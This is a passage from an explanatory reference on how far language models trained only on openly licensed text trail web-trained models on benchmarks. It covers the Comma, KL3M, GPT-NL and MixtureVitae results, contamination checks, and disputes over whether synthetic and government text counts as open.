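| XCOPA (causes and effects) | 54.1 | 59.3 | 51.8 |

The Pleias model matches Gemma on grammar. On the other two tests, which require some understanding of events, it is only slightly better than guessing and clearly behind Gemma. It beats OLMo on all three, but the comparison is multilingual and OLMo was trained mostly on English, which puts OLMo at a disadvantage. The smaller Pleias model is slightly ahead of Gemma 3 270M on grammar and slightly behind it on the other tests.

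Less evidence is available for KL3M. Bommarito and colleagues mention their small models but give no benchmark scores for them. The model card, ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-1.7b Model*, reports perplexities of 18.25 on Wikipedia, 9.61 on news and 2.00 on legal text. It also states that the model outperforms many larger ones on legal text, but includes no comparison that would let a reader check this. Other models' published perplexities are hard to compare with these because KL3M has its own tokenizer.

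Perplexity can at least be compared between KL3M models that share a tokenizer. ALEA Institute's *kl3m-170m Model* lists perplexities of 19.58, 11.20 and 2.31 for a model a tenth the size. The larger model's perplexity is about 14% lower on news and 13% lower on legal text, but only 7% lower on Wikipedia, which the KL3M corpus excludes. This could mean that extra parameters help less where the corpus has little relevant text, although the two models may differ in other ways.

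### GPT-NL

The Dutch model GPT-NL shows how easily one can read too much into a weak finished model. The research organization TNO is building it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes. GPT-NL isn't an open-license model in the strict sense, because it also uses copyrighted text under negotiated deals. TNO expected the best-known deal, with Dutch news publishers, to double the amount of high-quality Dutch training text (*Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL*, 2025).

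The benchmark results so far are poor. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) discusses an analysis by Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the forensic institute's part of the GPT-NL project until September 2025. He compared GPT-NL with GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2 on four Dutch tests, and at least two of the three beat it on each test. GPT-NL did barely better than guessing on factual knowledge.

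Open Future adds a comparison with Apertus-8B, a Swiss model trained on web text, excluding sites that had opted out. Apertus is smaller than GPT-NL and has no special focus on Dutch, yet it did better on all four tests. Open Future acknowledges that this isn't a controlled experiment, but concludes that GPT-NL performs worse because it wasn't trained on unlicensed web text.

That may be part of the explanation, but there are several others:

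- The project had a starting budget of €13.5 million and a team of about 25 people, according to TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026).
- By Rijgersberg's estimate, the corpus had fewer than 55 billion Dutch tokens, about 10% of the total. This is partly a result of the data policy, but it also reflects how little Dutch text there is under *any* license compared with English.
- The developers left out Wikipedia, which is openly licensed, because they worried that its share-alike condition might apply to the model. An open-license corpus with different rules could include it.
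- The scores come from a version that hadn't yet had instruction tuning, a later training stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Rijgersberg expects this to help only a little.

Avoiding unlicensed web text doesn't by itself leave a model close to guessing on factual questions, at least in English. Comma-2T's training data included no deliberately collected closed text, yet the model scored 49.8 on the English MMLU, ahead of Llama 2 7B, one of the models in Rijgersberg's comparison.

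GPT-NL may also have improved since those tests. In February 2026, TNO reported that the model already summarized text better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3", whereas Open Future rates its summaries as on par with those of a small model that can't summarize Dutch well. Outsiders couldn't easily check either claim, because only selected partners had access to the beta version. A public release is expected at the end of 2026, according to CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL*.

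## How large is the gap when only the training data differ?

When only the training data differ, models trained on the best strictly open corpus score about 3 to 7 percentage points lower on common benchmarks than models trained on well-filtered web corpora. Models trained on MixtureVitae, a newer corpus, come within 1 point, but MixtureVitae relies heavily on synthetic text, and researchers disagree about whether such a corpus is still open.

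### Seven corpora, 28 billion tokens each

Kandpal and colleagues used the same recipe to train 1.7-billion-parameter models on seven corpora, including the filtered Common Pile (the Comma dataset), and scored each model on seven tests of common sense and knowledge. Guessing every answer would give an average of about 29. The last column, calculated for this reference, shows how far each model's average is above that.

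| Corpus | License status | Average score | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Unrestricted | 43.7 | 14.7 |
| OSCAR | Unrestricted | 40.9 | 11.9 |
| **Comma** | Open | **40.8** | **11.8** |
| The Pile | Unrestricted | 39.6 | 10.6 |
| Common Corpus | Open | 37.6 | 8.6 |
| Open License Corpus | Open | 37.3 | 8.3 |
| KL3M | Open | 36.2 | 7.2 |

The model trained on Comma scores 2.9 points lower than the one trained on FineWeb, so it learned about 80% as much of what these tests measure. But it is level with the model trained on OSCAR, a web corpus with relatively little filtering, and slightly ahead of the one trained on the Pile. FineWeb and OSCAR are both web corpora, and their models differ by 2.8 points, so at this scale the choice of web pages matters about as much as the choice between open and unrestricted text.

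Curation also helps explain why Comma beat the three other open corpora on every test. For example, nobody had filtered the multilingual Common Corpus for training a model, so its low score is a poor guide to how well a model trained on open text could perform.

The gap varies widely across tests. On ARC (school science) and MMLU, Comma at least matched FineWeb, and Kandpal and colleagues rank it first of all seven corpora. On HellaSwag, it scored 39.9 against FineWeb's 48.2, and this test accounts for about 40% of the difference in the averages. Comma also scored clearly below all three unrestricted corpora on PIQA and CommonSenseQA, another test of everyday knowledge.

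The pattern is the same as in SILO and the 7-billion-parameter Comma models, and Kandpal and colleagues again attribute it to the corpus, which contains plenty of science and little about everyday life. The evidence is better here because differences in training methods can't explain the pattern.

Another of their experiments supports this. About 0.5% of the Comma dataset consists of ready-made exercises, such as questions with answers, from a project called the Data Provenance Initiative. To check that these didn't give Comma an unfair advantage, the team trained another model without them. Most scores barely changed, but the HellaSwag score fell noticeably, possibly because the exercises contain everyday material that Comma's other sources lack.

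Two choices in the setup may have helped Comma. The team had set the mixing weights using these same tests, and it doubled the weight decay because this slightly improved results. But the team also kept source code in the dataset, which may have lowered Comma's scores on these tests.

### Ten times as much training

A second group ran a longer comparison. In *open-sci-ref-0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) used one recipe to train models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on a range of well-known corpora. Their expanded 2026 edition, *open-sci-ref-0.02*, adds the Comma dataset, the English part of Common Corpus, and MixtureVitae, which Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MixtureVitae*. At least four people, including Nezhurina, worked on both open-sci-ref and MixtureVitae, so the study is independent of the Common Pile team but not of the MixtureVitae team.

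The table gives scores in percent for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens. The last row is this reference's calculation.

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | MixtureVitae | Comma | Common Corpus (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA | 21 | 49 | 21 | 19 |
| MMLU | 26 | 39 | 27 | 25 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 65 | 73 | 62 | 62 |
| ARC-Challenge | 48 | 41 | 36 | 32 |
| ARC-Easy | 77 | 72 | 63 | 61 |
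| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 42 | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| HellaSwag | 67 | 55 | 53 | 45 |
| PIQA | 77 | 71 | 71 | 66 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 82 | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 62 | 59 | 60 | 56 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 56 | 49 | 54 | 49 |
| **Average of all 11** | **57** | **56** | **50** | **47** |
| **Without CommonSenseQA and MMLU** | **64** | **59** | **56** | **53** |

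Comma is about 7 points behind FineWeb-Edu, the selection of educational pages from FineWeb. Two other web corpora in the study, DCLM and Nemotron-CC-HQ, rank above FineWeb-Edu, although Nemotron-CC-HQ also contains synthetic text.

The Pile and SlimPajama (a cleaned mix of web pages, books and code) rank below FineWeb-Edu and another web corpus, HPLT 2.0. Nezhurina and colleagues plot the averages for these corpora without giving the numbers. They write that Comma and Common Corpus trail the unrestricted corpora by a large margin, which suggests that Comma is behind even the Pile in this comparison. In the 28-billion-token test, however, Comma was 1.2 points ahead of the Pile.

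The gap is about 4 points larger in the study with longer training (7 points versus 2.9), but the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the increase to training length.

One difference is the web corpus used as the baseline. Comma matched FineWeb on ARC, but on ARC-Challenge, the harder half of that test, it scored 12 points below FineWeb-Edu. In the 2025 edition of the study, a model trained on C4, a general web corpus, scored 34 on ARC-Challenge and one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 44, so choosing educational pages can add about 10 points. Comma scored 36, about the same as C4. Its advantage in science seems to hold only over web text not selected for educational content.

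The tests differ too. The longer study adds four tests and drops one, and it gives the model ten worked examples before most questions, whereas Kandpal and colleagues gave none. Results can differ even on a test that both studies use. On CommonSenseQA, FineWeb clearly beat Comma after 28 billion tokens, but in the longer study FineWeb-Edu and Comma both score 21 after 300 billion tokens, about what guessing among five options would give. The two groups presumably posed the questions differently.

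The recipe may also favor FineWeb-Edu, since Nezhurina and colleagues tuned it on that corpus and C4, then applied it unchanged to the others. They argue that tuning separately for each corpus would confound data quality with tuning effort. That choice seems right to me, but it means that the 7 points measure the effect of swapping corpora under one recipe. Comma might do somewhat better with a recipe tuned for it.

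There is better evidence that the gap could grow with model size. Nezhurina and colleagues find that differences between corpora become more visible in larger models, while most corpora keep their rank. The exception is MixtureVitae, which is at or near the bottom for models of 0.13 billion parameters but close to FineWeb-Edu at 1.7 billion, so anyone who tested only the smallest model would have dismissed it. Rankings could change again between 1.7 billion parameters and the much larger models people use, and neither study includes a larger model trained under identical conditions.

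### How MixtureVitae nearly closes the gap

The fuller of two published versions of MixtureVitae has 422 billion tokens. Much of it resembles other open corpora, with Wikipedia, scientific papers, company filings, patents and 53 billion tokens of code. It differs in having a large amount of instruction and reasoning text, such as questions with answers, math problems with worked solutions, and programming exercises. Language models wrote most of this text. The sources in Nguyen and colleagues' audit of synthetic data total roughly 230 billion tokens, over half the corpus, although some are only partly synthetic.

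The team added this text because people rarely publish step-by-step reasoning or conversations under open licenses. Adding it improves different scores than collecting more blogs or news would.

MixtureVitae's average is within 1 point of FineWeb-Edu's, but this depends on two tests. It leads by 28 points on CommonSenseQA and 13 on MMLU, where FineWeb-Edu is close to guessing. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu leads by 64 to 59, and Comma scores 56. The share of Comma's deficit that MixtureVitae makes up on those nine is

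$$\frac{58.7-55.9}{64.0-55.9}\approx 35\%$$

compared with about 90% on all 11. Of the nine, it beats FineWeb-Edu only on BoolQ, and its training text includes exercises made from BoolQ. On HellaSwag, the test that best exposes the missing everyday text, it is only 2 points above Comma and still 12 below FineWeb-Edu.

The jump on CommonSenseQA and MMLU may partly reflect practice with multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledge. In the 2025 edition, Nezhurina and colleagues gave this explanation for the results of Nemotron-CC-HQ, which also contains synthetic instruction-like text. Models trained on it were the only ones in that edition to score well above chance on MMLU.

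The DCLM results also suggest that scores on MMLU and CommonSenseQA can change abruptly. Between the two editions, the scores of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of DCLM rose from 24 to 40 on MMLU and from 19 to 47 on CommonSenseQA, but only from 70 to 74 on HellaSwag. The corpus, model size and training budget were the same, so something other than the corpus must have caused most of the increase.

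### Math, code and leaked test questions

The math and code results are less likely to reflect only familiarity with a format, because the model has to produce an answer itself. The table shows scores in percent for models with 1.7 billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems. SmolLM2 is a model from the company Hugging Face, and its Instruct version is instruction-tuned.

| Model or training corpus | Training tokens | GSM8K | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
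|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MixtureVitae** | 300 billion | **53** | **32** | **38** |
| Comma | 300 billion | 6 | 13 | 22 |
| Common Corpus | 300 billion | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1 trillion | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DCLM | 1 trillion | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| SmolLM2 | 11 trillion | 31 | 1 | 35 |
| SmolLM2-Instruct | 11 trillion | 37 | 28 | 37 |

To find out where these gains come from, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens with different parts of the corpus left out. Leaving out the instruction and math text eliminated nearly all of the math score (GSM8K fell from 47 to 3) and lowered the coding score (MBPP) from 34 to 14. Leaving out the web text had much less effect, with scores of 41 on GSM8K and 33 on MBPP.

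An obvious worry is that the corpus contains the test questions. The team searched all 346 million documents for runs of 13 words that also appear in the tests, after removing common words. It flagged 0.14% of the documents, most of them because of overlaps with the two code tests, which may just be common snippets of code. It then made several checks:

- It removed every test question with a match and scored the models again. MixtureVitae scored 54 on the remaining 1,235 of 1,319 GSM8K problems, and still 38 on the remaining 331 of 500 MBPP problems.
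- It retrained a model without three parts of the corpus that had many matches with MMLU. The MMLU score didn't change.
- It removed every flagged document and trained a model on 300 billion tokens of what was left. This model did slightly better than the original.

These checks make it unlikely that copied questions explain the results, but they have gaps. The search can't find reworded questions. The team avoided looser matching because it tends to flag harmless text. The published rescoring leaves out HumanEval, which had the most overlap. The list of tests searched also doesn't include CommonSenseQA, where MixtureVitae has its largest lead over FineWeb-Edu.

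Even without any leak, the corpus prepares a model unusually well for GSM8K because it includes the practice problems that come with the test and several large collections of synthetic solutions to problems from GSM8K and similar sources. This is legitimate training data, but 53% may overstate the model's ability on unfamiliar kinds of math. The team notes that a model trained on its generated word problems may handle new numbers but still fail when the structure of a problem changes, and it leaves this question for later work.

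The comparison also depends on when a model is trained on instructions. MixtureVitae includes them in pretraining, so its model has already had training that the web-trained models would normally get later. SmolLM2's HumanEval score rose from 1 to 28 with instruction tuning, so a model that scores low before that stage can score much higher after it. Neither study gave the models trained on different corpora the same instruction tuning and then compared them, so we don't know how much of MixtureVitae's lead would remain.

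Developers who use unrestricted web text can also add synthetic exercises, as with code in the Comma comparison. The fairest test of the license gap would therefore compare MixtureVitae with FineWeb-Edu plus the same exercises, but neither study reports that comparison. I expect the web-based mixture would score higher on common-sense benchmarks, given how far MixtureVitae trails on HellaSwag, PIQA and COPA. On math, the two might score about the same.

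### Is MixtureVitae open?

Nguyen and colleagues call their corpus "permissive-first" and "risk-mitigated", and don't claim that it is strictly open. They describe Comma, Common Corpus and KL3M as strictly permissive. The dispute is over two kinds of material.

The larger amount is synthetic text. Nguyen and colleagues mostly accept such text, including web pages rewritten by a model, if the model has a permissive license and the text was based on material that was permissively licensed or in the public domain. Kandpal and colleagues exclude all text written by language models because they worry about the text those models learned from. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, wrote some of the programming exercises, and its developer, Alibaba, didn't restrict its training to open text.

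The other material is about 11 billion tokens from government websites. Unlike US federal works, pages from other governments are often copyrighted. For those pages, Nguyen and colleagues rely on fair use, a US doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and on a European exception for text and data mining. They argue that governments publish this material for the public, that training doesn't compete with it, and that it has hardly any market to damage. They also excluded pages with phrases such as "all rights reserved".

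This may be a good legal argument, but it doesn't make the pages openly licensed, because the Open Definition requires permission and fair use is a reason for not needing it. The team also cites two US district court rulings that found training on books to be fair use. If courts extend that reasoning, it would also cover a lot of ordinary web text, and developers would have less need for an open corpus.

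The legal status of synthetic text is unsettled, but its use also complicates measuring the gap. When a model trained on unrestricted text writes exercises, they can pass on some of what it learned. MixtureVitae therefore shows that developers can get good results while collecting little unlicensed text themselves, but not that they could get the same results if no one had trained on unlicensed text.

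Nguyen and colleagues tested leaving out the most doubtful part of the corpus, about 17 billion tokens or 4% of the total, and the average score barely changed. That part includes solutions written by Meta's Llama, whose license restricts reuse, and exercises based on reviews from Amazon and other commercial sites. But the rest of the corpus still includes a lot of text generated by models like Qwen2.5-Coder, so the broader objection still applies.

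A model trained only on open text could write the exercises instead, though a model like Comma may not be good enough at math to write reliable solutions. Programs can also generate problems from templates without a language model, but such problems make up only about 4.7 billion of MixtureVitae's tokens, or roughly 1%.
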